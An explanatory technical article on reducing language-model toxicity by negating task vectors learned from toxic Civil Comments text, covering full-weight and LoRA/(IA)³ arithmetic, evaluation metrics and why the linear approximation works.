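# Detoxifying language models by subtracting weights learned from toxic text

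## What does it mean to subtract toxicity from a model's weights?

A language model predicts text by assigning a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next in a passage. Choosing one of these tokens, adding it to the passage, and running the model again enough times produces a paragraph. The predictions depend on the model's weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts. Most early detoxification work used GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. Even its smallest version has more than a hundred million weights.

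Language models sometimes write abusive text. Researchers call such text "toxic", usually meaning that it is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable in a way that drives people out of a discussion. One way to reduce it is to train a copy of the model on toxic text, measure how much each weight changed, and shift the original model's weights in the opposite direction. *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues, December 2022) proposed this method. *Composing Parameter-Efficient Modules with Arithmetic Operations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, June 2023) applied it to adapters, which are small sets of weights added to a model.

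### Why the toxicity is there at all

In the first and longest phase of training, a model repeatedly predicts the next token in real text, and training adjusts its weights to make the actual next token a little more probable. This requires a great deal of text, which comes largely from the web. Web text contains insults and threats, so weights that predict it well will also predict insults and threats where those tend to occur. In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) found a significant amount of offensive material in the 40 gigabytes of English web text used to train GPT-2, along with articles from unreliable news sites and articles that had circulated in banned Internet communities.

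Language models can produce toxic text even when the user doesn't ask for it. Gehman and colleagues sampled text from five models without a prompt, and within 100 samples each model could be expected to produce something that a standard classifier scored above 0.5 on a toxicity scale from 0 to 1. Some harmless prompts also led every model to produce toxic text. Many of these ended in an opening quotation mark or broke off partway through a stock phrase, as in "full of".

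A model that has been through only this phase is a base model. It only continues text, so it may respond to a question with more questions. Developers usually then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller dataset they choose, starting from its existing weights. If the dataset pairs requests with good answers, the result is an instruction-tuned model, which mostly does what the user asks. Alpaca-LoRA, for instance, is an instruction-tuned version of LLaMA, a family of base models that Meta released in 2023. Fine-tuning makes a model better at producing whatever kind of text is in the dataset, whether that is court judgments or insults.

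### The task vector and its negation

Fine-tuning a model on toxic text produces a second set of weights, one for one with the first. Subtract the first set from the second and the result is the task vector:

τ = fine-tuned weights − original weights

The "task" in the name is whatever the fine-tuning data train the model to do, which here is writing toxic comments. Negation then gives the edited model:

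edited weights = original weights − λτ

The scaling coefficient λ sets how much of the task vector τ to subtract. If toxic fine-tuning moved a weight from 0.50 to 0.53, its entry in τ is 0.03. With λ = 0 the edited weight stays at 0.50, with λ = 0.5 it is 0.485, and with λ = 1 it is 0.47. The same calculation, with the same λ, applies to every other weight in the model.

Subtracting toxicity means deliberately training the model to produce toxic text, recording how its weights change, and then changing the original weights in the opposite direction.

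Subtracting toxicity changes a very large number of weights by small amounts, in proportions set by fine-tuning the model on toxic text. The method doesn't require knowing where in the model the toxicity is stored, or whether it is stored in any one place. If you draw a straight line from the toxic model's weights through the original model's and keep going, the edited model is on the extension, at a point no training run reached. It isn't obvious in advance that a model at such a point would write decent English, let alone polite English.

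Once τ exists, trying a new λ takes one multiplication and one subtraction per weight and no further training. The edited model has the same size and speed as the original. The original model and the one fine-tuned on toxic text must have the same architecture, since otherwise their weights do not pair up. Ilharco and colleagues also used only fine-tuned models that started from the same pre-trained weights.

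Full fine-tuning can change every weight, so its task vector has one number for each weight in the model. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) trains far fewer numbers. It freezes each chosen weight matrix W, trains two small matrices, A and B, and adds their product BA to W. If W is 1,000 by 1,000 and the inner dimension of the product (the rank) is 8, then A and B hold 16,000 numbers, compared with a million in W. Together, A and B form a LoRA adapter. Because W stays fixed, BA is already the change in the weights, and there is no need to subtract the original weights from the fine-tuned ones. Negation means adding −λBA to W instead of BA, and the minus sign can be applied by flipping the sign of either A or B, but not both. Zhang and colleagues worked out negation for LoRA and for (IA)³, an even smaller adapter that rescales some of the signals passing through the model.

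### Where the idea came from, and what people did before

Ilharco and colleagues used task vectors for more than detoxification. They added them together to make one model that could do several jobs, and combined them by analogy, as in "king is to queen as man is to woman". They also tried negation on image classifiers, for example by subtracting the skill of recognising traffic signs and then checking accuracy on ImageNet, a general collection of photographs. ImageNet was the control task, a test unrelated to the edit that shows whether the edit harmed the model's other abilities. Zhang and colleagues repeated the negation experiment on toxic text with adapters, then extended it to Alpaca-LoRA.

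Researchers already had several ways of making a model less toxic. The simplest is to continue training it on clean text. Gehman and colleagues did this with GPT-2, using web documents that a classifier had rated non-toxic.

Gradient ascent and negation both reverse the effect of training on toxic text, but at different times. Ordinary training changes the weights to make the training text more probable. Gradient ascent reverses the sign of each update, so every step makes the toxic text less probable, and training can keep lowering that probability indefinitely. Negation first trains the model on toxic text in the ordinary way, then reverses the resulting weight change once, by an amount that λ controls.

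Other methods steer the model as it generates text, without changing its weights. A word filter sets the probability of every swearword on a list to zero. PPLM, a more elaborate method, uses a toxicity classifier to adjust the model's internal state during generation, which adds computation for every sentence.

### The toxic text

Ilharco and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both took the toxic comments they used for fine-tuning from Civil Comments, a commenting plugin for independent news sites. According to the dataset catalogue of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, the comments appeared on about 50 English-language sites between 2015 and 2017, and the company behind the plugin released them as a public archive when it shut down. Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, then paid for human labels. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan,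 Dixon and colleagues, 2019) reports that crowd workers rated each comment as very toxic, toxic, not toxic or hard to say. Of the 1.8 million comments, 8 percent were labelled toxic.

The toxicity label attached to each comment is the fraction of raters who called it toxic. *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (2023) reports that up to ten people usually rated each comment, with more for selected comments. Both detoxification papers kept only comments with a label above 0.8, so with ten raters at least nine had to agree. This left Zhang and colleagues with 32,464 comments. The label measures how many raters found a comment toxic, not how toxic it was, so a mild insult would pass the filter if nearly everyone considered it toxic.

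### The measuring instruments

To avoid rating thousands of model outputs by hand, the researchers use a classifier that assigns each text a toxicity score between 0 and 1. Detoxify is an open-source classifier that Laura Hanu and the company Unitary published in 2020. Ilharco and colleagues used it to score a thousand outputs from each model, starting each output with the words "I don't care if this is controversial" to make toxic text more likely. Zhang and colleagues used the same opening and the same classifier. The researchers summarize the scores with the average toxicity score and the toxic generation rate, which is the share of outputs that the classifier counts as toxic.

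Papers differ in what they count as toxic. Zhang and colleagues use a cutoff score of 0.8, while Gehman and colleagues used 0.5 with a different classifier. Two toxic generation rates are comparable only if the classifier and the cutoff match.

The other classifier is the Perspective API, a free, fast online service that Jigsaw has run since 2017 and that scores short texts for toxicity. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) found 241 papers that use or study it, including 61 that used it to evaluate language models. Jigsaw gave the Civil Comments raters the same guidelines that it publishes for Perspective, so the labels on the toxic training text and this classifier's scores reflect the same notion of toxicity. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* sets December 31, 2026 as the service's last day.

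RealToxicityPrompts, the test set that Gehman and colleagues built, also uses Perspective to score toxicity. They drew sentences from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, taking 25,000 from each of four bands of toxicity score because toxic sentences are rare online and a plain random sample would have contained few. They then cut every sentence in half and used the first halves as prompts. There are around 100,000 prompts, some 22,000 of which are themselves toxic. To test a model, researchers give it a prompt and score what it writes next. In the standard protocol, as *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023) describes it, they report results for toxic and non-toxic prompts separately.

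The usual summary is expected maximum toxicity. The model writes 25 continuations of each prompt, the classifier scores them, and the result is the average of the highest scores across all prompts. This is a worst-case measure, unlike the toxic generation rate. If a model has a toxic generation rate of 4 percent on every prompt, the chance that at least one of 25 independent continuations is toxic is 1 − 0.96²⁵, or about 64 percent, so the highest score will be toxic on most prompts. A method can therefore cut the toxic generation rate steeply and still leave expected maximum toxicity high.

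None of these figures would notice if the edit had wrecked the model. A model that emits gibberish insults no one, and would score close to perfect. So the experiments also measure perplexity, which tracks how badly a model predicts ordinary text. Run the model over a passage, take the probability that it gave to each token that actually came next, and compute

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) Σ log pᵢ )

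where pᵢ is the probability of the i-th token and N is the number of tokens. If the model gave every correct token a probability of 1/16, the perplexity is 16, as though it were guessing among 16 equally likely candidates each time. Lower is better. The passage comes from WikiText-103, a standard collection of Wikipedia articles, and it plays the part for text that ImageNet played for the image classifiers. It is a narrow control task. A jump in perplexity is good evidence that the edit has damaged the model, but a steady figure vouches only for its ability to predict encyclopedia prose, and a model could lose a good deal else (arithmetic, say, or the knack of following an instruction) without the number moving much.

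## How is the edited model built, step by step?

Building the edited model takes one ordinary fine-tuning run, followed by arithmetic on the weights. Mistakes happen in the arithmetic, because an adapter is a pair of matrices (or, for (IA)³, a set of multipliers), and negating either is less simple than negating τ.

### Full weights

Ilharco and colleagues started with the GPT-2 models available for download from Hugging Face. They fine-tuned these on the Civil Comments texts with a toxicity label above 0.8, using the same training objective as in pre-training. They used the labels only to select the comments and did not include them in the training text.

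They trained for 5 epochs (passes over the data) with a batch size of 32, so the model processed 32 comments before each weight update. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, was 0.00001. AdamW, a standard algorithm, turned the prediction errors into updates. Zhang and colleagues used the same learning rate, number of epochs and batch size when they repeated the experiment for comparison with adapters. Their 32,464 comments gave about 1,015 updates per epoch and a little over 5,000 in total.

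This leaves two files of weights, the original and the toxic one, and a program applies the negation formula to them entry by entry. Every weight has a counterpart because fine-tuning GPT-2 on more text adds no new weights. A model fine-tuned to sort text into categories, however, usually gains a new output layer with no counterpart in the original. Ilharco and colleagues suggest editing only the shared weights in such cases, but they left that for future work.

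Substituting the definition of τ into the formula for negation gives an equivalent form that will be useful below:

edited weights = (1 + λ) · original weights − λ · toxic weights

For the weight that toxic fine-tuning moved from 0.50 to 0.53, with λ = 0.5, this gives 1.5 × 0.50 − 0.5 × 0.53 = 0.485, as before. The two coefficients add up to 1 for any λ, so the edit doesn't change a weight that toxic training left unchanged. Any correct rule for adapters must also leave such weights unchanged.

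Ilharco and colleagues built an edited model for every λ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 and used a limit on perplexity to choose among them.

### LoRA adapters

A layer of the model multiplies its input x by a weight matrix W. With a LoRA adapter attached, the output is Wx + BAx. Zhang and colleagues attached adapters to the query and value projection matrices in each layer's attention component, which mixes information from earlier tokens into the current one. A starts as random numbers and B as zeros, so BA is zero and training begins from exactly the original model.

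They trained the adapters at rank 8 for 10 epochs, with a learning rate of 0.0005 and batches of 96 comments. They used no weight decay (a steady pull on the weights towards zero) and a dropout of 0.1, which switches off a random tenth of the adapter's inputs at each step. The learning rate is fifty times the one for full fine-tuning, but there are fewer updates, about 3,400. GPT-2 Large, the version they edited, has 36 layers and represents each token as 1,280 numbers, so two rank-8 adapters per layer have about 1.5 million trained weights in total, compared with about 774 million weights in the whole model.

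Now for the minus sign. With full weights you can negate τ by flipping the sign of every number in it. Someone who treats the adapter as just another list of numbers will do the same to A and B, and the two minus signs cancel:

(−B)(−A) = BA

If B = 2 and A = 1.5, the adapter adds their product, 3, to the weight. Flipping the sign of one of them makes the adapter add −3 instead, but flipping both leaves the product at 3. Zhang and colleagues flipped the sign of B and kept A unchanged.

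The researchers also deliberately tested the mistake of flipping the signs of both A and B. The two minus signs cancel when A and B are multiplied, so this attaches the toxic adapter at full strength. GPT-2 Large with the original toxic adapter produced toxic text in 34.3 percent of its outputs, with an average toxicity score of 0.43 and a perplexity of 17.00. All three figures were the same after both signs were flipped. Because the algebra guarantees this match, the experiment is mainly a check on the software, but it also shows how much the mistake matters. The unedited GPT-2 produced toxic text in only 5.8 percent of its outputs, and the model with B alone flipped did so in 0.1 percent.

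The mistake is easy to make with standard tools. *Merging Adapters*, a documentation page for AdapterHub's adapters software library, describes how to unlearn a skill by giving its adapter a negative weight. By default, however, the library applies that weight to both A and B. With a weight of −1, a toxic LoRA adapter becomes −B and −A, and the two minus signs cancel when the matrices are multiplied, which gives the toxic adapter again. The user has to select a different option that makes only B negative. The library also rescales weights by default, so the user must turn that off as well to apply a weight of exactly −0.5.

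### (IA)³ adapters

(IA)³ learns three lists of multipliers for each layer instead of a pair of matrices. One list rescales the attention keys, another the attention values, and the third the activations inside the feed-forward part of the layer, which processes each token separately. The adapter replaces each signal h with l × h, where l is the multiplier. Every l starts at 1, so the model is unchanged before training. Zhang and colleagues trained (IA)³ with the same learning rate, number of epochs and batch size as LoRA.

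What should negation mean here? The adapter changes the signal by l × h − h, which is (l − 1) × h. The negated adapter should change it by the same amount in the other direction, so its multiplier l′ has to satisfy

(l′ − 1) × h = −(l − 1) × h

which gives l′ = 2 − l. If toxic training raised a multiplier from 1 to 1.1, negation sets it to 0.9. A multiplier still at 1 stays at 1.

Flipping the sign of l gives −1.1 instead of 0.9. This reverses the signal, even where toxic training had no effect, since 1 becomes −1. When Zhang and colleagues tried this, GPT-2's perplexity rose from 16.44 to 843.83. Lowering λ should make an edit gentler, but here it raised perplexity further, to about 59,000 at λ = 0.6 and 3 billion at λ = 0.1. Both are worse than guessing uniformly at random from GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, which would give a perplexity of about 50,000. Perplexity probably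 rose because they were scaling −l, so a smaller λ pushed every multiplier towards 0 and shut the signals off, instead of bringing them back towards 1.

Both also had a toxic generation rate of zero, compared with 0.9 percent for the correctly negated (IA)³ adapter, which had a perplexity of 16.92.

### Where λ goes

So far the adapter edits have been at full strength. To subtract only part of a LoRA adapter, multiply one of its matrices by λ. Multiply both and the result is

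(−λB)(λA) = −λ²BA

This removes a quarter of the toxic change at λ = 0.5, though the user presumably wanted to remove half, and a hundredth at λ = 0.1.

Zhang and colleagues write the scaled version as a negation sign followed by λθ, where θ stands for all the adapter's parameters. Read literally, this scales both LoRA matrices. AdapterHub implements it that way in the option it attributes to them, multiplying A by the absolute value of the weight and B by the signed weight. But the notation can't be literal for (IA)³, because it would give 2 − λl, which doubles every signal at λ = 0 when it should change nothing. The sensible formula is 1 − λ(l − 1), and the reasonable perplexity at λ = 0.6 suggests that they used something equivalent. The notation is therefore weak evidence of how they scaled LoRA.

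This doesn't affect the main result, which uses λ = 1 for LoRA, because 1² = 1. It does matter when reading a plot of toxicity against λ or reusing a value of λ in different software.

### Subtracting from a model that already has an adapter

Alpaca-LoRA's instruction-following skill comes from a LoRA adapter added to LLaMA. To detoxify the model, Zhang and colleagues continued training that adapter on toxic replies to instructions, at rank 16 with a learning rate of 0.0001, for 1,200 updates of 128 examples each. The resulting toxic adapter still contains the instruction-following skill, so subtracting the whole adapter would remove that skill along with the toxicity.

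They therefore subtract only what changed during the toxic training:

new adapter = original adapter − λ · (toxic adapter − original adapter)
= (1 + λ) · original adapter − λ · toxic adapter

The formula is the same as for full weights, with adapters in place of models. At λ = 0.4, the value used for Alpaca, the edited adapter is 1.4 times the original adapter minus 0.4 times the toxic one.

"1.4 times an adapter" is ambiguous when the adapter is a pair of matrices, B and A. One option is to multiply each BA first and then combine the products. Another is to combine the two Bs and the two As separately, then multiply the results. A third keeps the sign rule from the single-adapter case, in which only B is negated.

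In the smallest possible example, every matrix is a single number. The original adapter has B = 1 and A = 1, so it adds 1 to the weight. The toxic adapter has B = 2 and A = 1.5, so it adds 3. With λ = 0.5, the coefficients are 1.5 and −0.5.

| Rule | Combined B | Combined A | Added to the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combine the products BA | – | – | 1.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 3 = 0 |
| Combine B and A separately | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.375 |
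| Combine separately, with only B negative | 0.5 | 2.25 | 1.125 |

The version that combines the products matches full-weight negation, because BA is the actual change to W. Toxic training raised BA from 1 to 3, so subtracting half of that increase from 1 gives 0.

How far off is it to combine B and A separately? Write the toxic matrices as B + ΔB and A + ΔA, where the Δs are what toxic training changed. Working with products gives

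BA − λ(ΔB·A + B·ΔA + ΔB·ΔA)

and working with the matrices separately gives

(B − λΔB)(A − λΔA) = BA − λ(ΔB·A + B·ΔA) + λ²ΔB·ΔA

The two differ by λ(1 + λ)·ΔB·ΔA. In the example that is 0.5 × 1.5 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.375, which is the full discrepancy. The example is extreme because toxic training doubled B. If it had changed B and A by 5 percent each, the discrepancy would be about 0.002 on an edit of about 0.05. The difference is proportional to the product of the two changes, so it shrinks quickly as they get smaller, and it may well be negligible after a short continuation of training.

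Keeping only B negative causes a worse problem, and small changes don't fix it. If toxic training changed nothing, as in the test for the full-weight case, the two adapters are identical and the edit should return the original adapter. Instead, the A matrices add up where they should partly cancel, and the result is (1 + 2λ) times the original. At λ = 0.4, this makes the instruction adapter 1.8 times as strong. Negating only B works for reversing a single adapter, but not for subtracting the difference between two.

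It isn't clear from the equations which of these rules Zhang and colleagues used. They define addition as adding matching parameters and negation as flipping the sign of B, and applying those definitions mechanically to their Alpaca formula gives the rule in the table's last row. But they describe the formula as computing the relative change in the adapter and then negating it, which suggests a different rule. The edited Alpaca was also about as helpful as before on ordinary instructions. I would count that as mild evidence against the last row, since nearly doubling an instruction adapter should be noticeable. Anyone reproducing the experiment should take the rule from the group's released code.

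Software for merging adapters offers the same choice. Hugging Face's *PEFT welcomes new merging methods* describes the options in PEFT, the company's library for adapters. The "linear" option combines the As and the Bs separately. The "svd" option combines the products, then uses a standard factorisation to squeeze the result back into two small matrices, which is approximate and needs a lot of GPU memory. The "cat" option avoids the approximation by placing the two adapters side by side in one larger adapter. For the subtraction here, that means

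B′ = [(1 + λ)B₁, −λB₂] and A′ = A₁ stacked on A₂

where 1 marks the original adapter and 2 the toxic one. Multiplied out, B′A′ is exactly (1 + λ)B₁A₁ − λB₂A₂. The price is size: two rank-16 adapters make one of rank 32. For (IA)³ the choice doesn't arise, and Hugging Face's *Model merging* guide describes a merging function without that setting, since there is only one list of multipliers to combine.

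People don't always want an exact merge. *Label Free Cross Task LoRA Merging with Null Space Compression* (Lee, 2026) reports that when LoRA adapters for different tasks are merged into one model with all their skills, methods that work directly on the small matrices do markedly better than methods designed for full weights. Subtraction, however, aims to reverse a particular change, which is the product BA.

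### What it costs and what it requires

The single fine-tuning run takes the most compute, and Zhang and colleagues used four A100 GPUs for it. After that, trying another λ mainly takes the time to test the resulting model.

Unlike a full-weight edit, a separate LoRA adapter slightly increases the computation in every layer it modifies, because the model has to compute BAx as well as Wx. Hugging Face notes that merging the adapter into the base weights removes the resulting delay. Here, merging means replacing W with W − λBA once, before generating any text.

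Keeping the adapter separate makes the edit easy to reverse. LoRA never changes W, so detaching the adapter restores the original model exactly. After a merge, the owner has to add λBA back or reload the original file. If the owner edited the full weights without LoRA, they need the original file or a copy of τ, which is as large as the model.

Publishing a detoxifying adapter of this kind also makes the toxic one available, because anyone else who has the files can reverse the negation too. A negated LoRA adapter consists of A and −B, and flipping the sign of B again restores the toxic adapter, which made a third of GPT-2's outputs toxic.

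Zhang and colleagues say that any arithmetic on adapters requires the adapters to be of the same kind and to share the same pre-trained model. With full weights, a mismatch in architecture is obvious because the matrices have different shapes, but a mismatch in starting weights is harder to spot. If someone fine-tunes one version of a model and subtracts the weights of another, τ contains the difference between the two versions as well as the effect of the toxic text, and negation reverses both.

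This problem is easy to miss with adapters, since an adapter trained on one version of the base model will load onto another without an error as long as the shapes match. *Audit Before You Merge* found such mismatches among adapters on public hubs, along with adapters that barely changed the weights. It proposes checking before merging that the base model matches and that the adapter changes the weights by a non-trivial amount. Both checks also apply to negation, where subtracting an adapter that learned almost nothing would be of little use.

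Zhang and colleagues also tried to start A from the same values in all the adapters they meant to combine. When they varied the starting values in experiments on adding adapters, merging helped slightly less. This is mostly not an issue for Alpaca, because the toxic adapter began as a copy of the original one.

Finally, the method needs toxic text to train on. Civil Comments provides this for English comments, but many other things a developer might want to remove have no labelled dataset. *Reveal and Release* (2025) instead searches for prompts that elicit what the model has learned about the target, and uses the model's answers as training data. It also replaces the single subtraction with a series of smaller edits that merge two types of LoRA adapter into the base model.

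## Why should moving away from a toxic model reduce toxicity?

Fine-tuning on toxic text makes insults more probable. The usual argument for negation is that a token's log-probability changes roughly linearly close to the original weights, so the opposite change in the weights should make insults less probable. Larger changes could in principle have any effect, because a neural network is a complicated function of its weights.

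### From weights to probabilities

Take one passage and one token that might come next. A first-order Taylor expansion approximates the token's log-probability near the original weights by a straight line:

log p(after a change) ≈ log p(original) + change · g

Here g is the gradient, a list of how fast log p rises as each weight increases. The dot means multiplying each weight's change by its entry in g and adding the results.

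Toxic fine-tuning changes the weights by τ, so

τ · g ≈ log p(toxic) − log p(original)

Negation changes them by −λτ, so

log p(edited) ≈ log p(original) − λ(τ · g)

Substituting the first of these into the second removes g, which nobody then has to compute:

log p(edited) ≈ (1 + λ) log p(original) − λ log p(toxic)

Without the logarithms, this is

p(edited) ≈ p(original) × (p(original) / p(toxic))^λ

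Suppose that after some passage the original model gives a slur a probability of 0.02 and the toxic copy gives it 0.20. With λ = 0.5, the slur falls to 0.02 × √0.1, or about 0.006. A common word with a probability of 0.10 in the original and 0.12 in the toxic copy falls only to about 0.091.

The results may not add up to 1, so the model has to rescale them. The table treats all the remaining tokens as a single token.

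| Token | Original | Toxic copy | Edited, before rescaling | Edited, after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The slur | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.0063 | 0.0058 |
| The common word | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.091 | 0.083 |
| Everything else | 0.88 | 0.68 | 1.001 | 0.911 |

Language models already do this rescaling. They compute a raw score for each token, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. If the logits were linear in the weights, the formula would be exact after rescaling.

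The edit needs no list of bad words, because it depends only on the ratio between the probabilities the two models give each token. A word that is abusive in one sentence and harmless in another has a different ratio in each. The reductions also multiply across tokens. If an insult takes three tokens, and each is ten times as probable in the toxic copy as in the original, then at λ = 0.5 each token falls to about a third of its original probability and the whole insult to about a thirtieth.

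This argument depends on the direction of the step. When Ilharco and colleagues moved GPT-2 by a random vector of the same size as τ, toxicity hardly changed.

### The same formula at generation time

*DExperts* (Liu, Sap and colleagues, 2021), published the year before the task-vector paper, instead runs a toxic model next to the original and combines their predictions token by token. It usually pairs this "anti-expert", trained on toxic text, with an "expert" trained on non-toxic text. The version with only an anti-expert raises the original model's probabilities and lowers those that the anti-expert favours, in the same form as the formula above.

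*Controlled Text Generation via Language Model Arithmetic* (Dekoninck, Fischer and colleagues, 2023) gives a general justification for combining models this way. It derives the next-token distribution that minimises a weighted sum of its KL divergences from several models' distributions. KL divergence measures how much two distributions differ, and is zero when they are identical. A negative weight on a model pushes the distribution away from that model. The solution is the softmax of the weighted average of the models' log-probabilities. With a weight of 1 + λ on the original model and −λ on the toxic one, the weights add up to 1 and the solution is the negation formula.

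Here the formula is exact, because the program applies it directly to the two models' outputs. The anti-expert can be smaller than the original model, as long as the two share a vocabulary, and the user can change λ from one reply to the next. Unlike negation, this method needs extra computation for every token. *DExperts* takes two to three times as long as the original model alone, depending on the size of the added models. Dekoninck and colleagues later cut the number of model calls by up to 64 percent by using faster models to propose several tokens before a slower one checks them.

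So if the linear approximation held perfectly, negation would be equivalent to decoding with an anti-expert. Ilharco and colleagues compared averaging the weights of two fine-tuned image classifiers with averaging their outputs. Across pairs of tasks, the accuracies of the two versions had a correlation of 0.99, with the averaged outputs slightly ahead. That is good evidence for linearity between trained models, but negation goes to a point beyond the original model, with a trained model on only one side of it.

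### What can break the argument

The straight line is only an approximation, and its error grows quickly with λ. To see how, let t measure the distance travelled from the original towards the toxic copy, so that t = 1 is the toxic copy and t = −λ is the edited model. Suppose a token's log-probability changes by st + ct², where s is the slope and c the curvature. Toxic fine-tuning then raises it by s + c, and the formula predicts that negation lowers it by λ(s + c). The actual change is −λs + λ²c. The two differ by

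λ(1 + λ)c

This error is 0.11c at λ = 0.1, 0.75c at λ = 0.5 and 2c at λ = 1. With c = 0.3, the slur in the example would fall to 0.0079 instead of 0.0063 at λ = 0.5, and to 0.0036 instead of 0.0020 at λ = 1. These errors are harmless on a slur, but they affect every token, and on ordinary words they damage the model's English.

In practice the curvature isn't small. Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, tested the straight-line account on CLIP, a family of models that match images to text descriptions. They fine-tuned CLIP on eight image tasks in the ordinary way, then applied the resulting task vectors to a linear approximation of the network. The linear version was much less accurate on individual tasks than the real fine-tuned models, so the curvature had clearly contributed to their accuracy. When all eight task vectors were added to the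 smallest model, the linear version averaged 57.1 percent accuracy and the real network 71.4 percent.

Task arithmetic still worked on the real network, so it must need something weaker than linearity. The researchers argue that it needs weight disentanglement, which means that each task vector changes the model's output only on inputs from its own task. A task vector for traffic signs, for instance, should not change the output for satellite photographs. In CLIP this roughly held near the original weights and broke down when the coefficients on two task vectors rose above 1. Weight disentanglement seems to come from pre-training. When the researchers started from random weights, fine-tuning on single tasks still worked to some extent (48.5 percent average accuracy in the smallest model), but adding the task vectors gave 5.5 percent, about the same as the untrained model.

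Toxic text fits this definition poorly because the definition assumes that different tasks have different inputs. Photographs of traffic signs can be separated from other photographs, but the same half-sentence can continue politely or abusively, so the edit has to change how the model continues it. At best, τ mostly affects the tokens that make a reply abusive.

The edit will also make some non-toxic words less likely. Because the toxic text consists of comments from news sites, fine-tuning also teaches the model to write short, opinionated remarks about politics. Suppose it raises the probability of "government" after some passage from 0.01 to 0.03. With λ = 0.5, the edited model gives the word a probability of about 0.006. The formula lowers a word's probability whether fine-tuning made the word more likely because the text is abusive or because it is a news comment.

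One remedy is to fine-tune a second copy on non-toxic comments and subtract only the difference between the two task vectors. To first order, this gives

p(edited) ≈ p(original) × (p(non-toxic copy) / p(toxic copy))^λ

If "government" has a probability of 0.03 in both copies, the ratio is 1 and the word keeps its original probability. If the slur has a probability of 0.01 in the non-toxic copy and 0.20 in the toxic one, it falls to about 0.0045. An expert and an anti-expert combine in this way at generation time. Ilharco and colleagues used a similar cancellation to turn a sentiment classifier for Amazon reviews into one for Yelp reviews. They added the task vector for plain Yelp text and subtracted the one for plain Amazon text, which adapted the classifier to the new subject without any Yelp labels. Later detoxification methods instead try to split τ into a toxic part and a shared part.

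### Fine-tuning a linearised model

If curvature causes trouble, one option is to remove it before fine-tuning. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues replaced the network f with its first-order approximation around the original weights,

f_lin(x) = f(x; original) + τ · ∇f(x; original)

where x is the input and ∇f is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights. They then fine-tuned this version, changing only τ. Its output is linear in τ, so at the level of the logits the negation formula holds exactly at any λ.

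To test forgetting, they subtracted each of the eight task vectors in turn. They chose the strength that lowered accuracy on the target task the most while the model kept 95 percent of its accuracy on ImageNet. The table gives average accuracy on the target tasks, so lower is better.

| Version | ViT-B/32 (smallest) | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 (largest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 48.4 | 55.2 | 64.4 |
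| Ordinary fine-tuning, then negation | 24.0 | 19.2 | 18.0 |
| Ordinary task vector in the linear approximation | 14.8 | 10.8 | 12.1 |
| Linearised fine-tuning, then negation | 10.9 | 11.3 | 7.9 |

ImageNet accuracy was about the same for all three edits. The third row is surprising because the linear approximation had done badly at the tasks themselves, yet reversing the ordinary task vector inside it removed more of each skill than reversing it in the real network. Curvature helps the model learn a task but makes the task harder to remove.

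Using this method for detoxification would add computation every time the model runs. The edited model is f_lin, which needs both the original weights and τ, and computes a derivative along with the ordinary output. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues put the extra computation at a constant factor, whatever the size of the model, but any extra computation gives up negation's main advantage over an anti-expert. It is also unknown whether the gain carries over to text, since these experiments all used image classifiers.

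*Dataless Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic via Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature* (2026) continues work on the linear version by adding a penalty, during linearised fine-tuning, on changes that a task vector makes to the model's behaviour on other tasks.

In *Platonic Task Arithmetic*, Park and Cho (2026) tested negation without shared weights. They recorded how fine-tuning one image-text model shifted its similarity scores between a set of images and a set of text labels, reversed the sign of those shifts, and solved for a linear change to another model's last layer that would reproduce them. On average, this lowered accuracy by 35.2 points on the target task and by 4.5 points on CIFAR-100, a general image set used as the control. Because the first model's weights never entered the second, the result supports the idea behind the first-order argument, that negation works by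 reversing a change in outputs. But the change to the last layer is linear by design, so the result is not evidence that large language models respond linearly to edits of all their weights.

### When negation works best

The formula suggests that negation should work best on behaviour that fine-tuning made much more likely. If a model already gives an insult a probability of 0.30 and toxic fine-tuning raises it only to 0.40, then negation at λ = 0.5 lowers it to 0.26. That is a reduction of about an eighth, compared with two thirds for the slur whose probability rose tenfold.

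Ilharco and colleagues found a similar pattern in their image classifiers. Negation removed more accuracy on tasks where fine-tuning had added more. In their largest model, fine-tuning on EuroSAT (satellite photographs) raised accuracy from 60.2 to 99.2 percent, and negation lowered it to 7.3. On SUN397 (photographs of scenes), fine-tuning raised accuracy only from 68.3 to 82.4 percent, and negation left it at 50.8. They suggest that when the gain is small, τ has a less clear direction, and so does its opposite. This implies that behaviour a model already shows strongly is harder to remove, which they name as a limitation of the method.

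The pattern is loose, however. Across the eight tasks, the correlation between gain and loss, calculated from the published accuracies, is about 0.54 in the smallest model and 0.25 in the largest. A correlation of 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, accounts for much of the scatter in the largest model. Its accuracy started at 76.4 percent, and fine-tuning added only 23 points, but negation removed nearly 74. A task also can't lose more accuracy than it started with, which blurs the relationship because the tasks with the most room to improve had the lowest starting accuracy.

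Across the three GPT-2 sizes, a larger rise in toxicity from fine-tuning did not go with a larger drop from negation. Toxic fine-tuning raised the toxic generation rate by 59 percentage points in GPT-2 Small, 50 in Medium and 52 in Large. Negation lowered the original rate by 1.2, 2.5 and 4.0 points respectively, so the model with the largest rise had the smallest drop. But these are three models on one task, while the image result compares many tasks, and all three models started below 5 percent, which leaves little room for the drops to differ.

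A better test would compare prompts within one model. The original model is already likely to continue a hostile prompt with abuse, so toxic fine-tuning has less to add, and negation should remove a smaller share of the toxicity. Ilharco and colleagues found that a lot of toxicity remained after negation on the hardest prompts in RealToxicityPrompts. This fits the prediction but is weak support for it, because hard prompts would leave more toxicity under almost any method.

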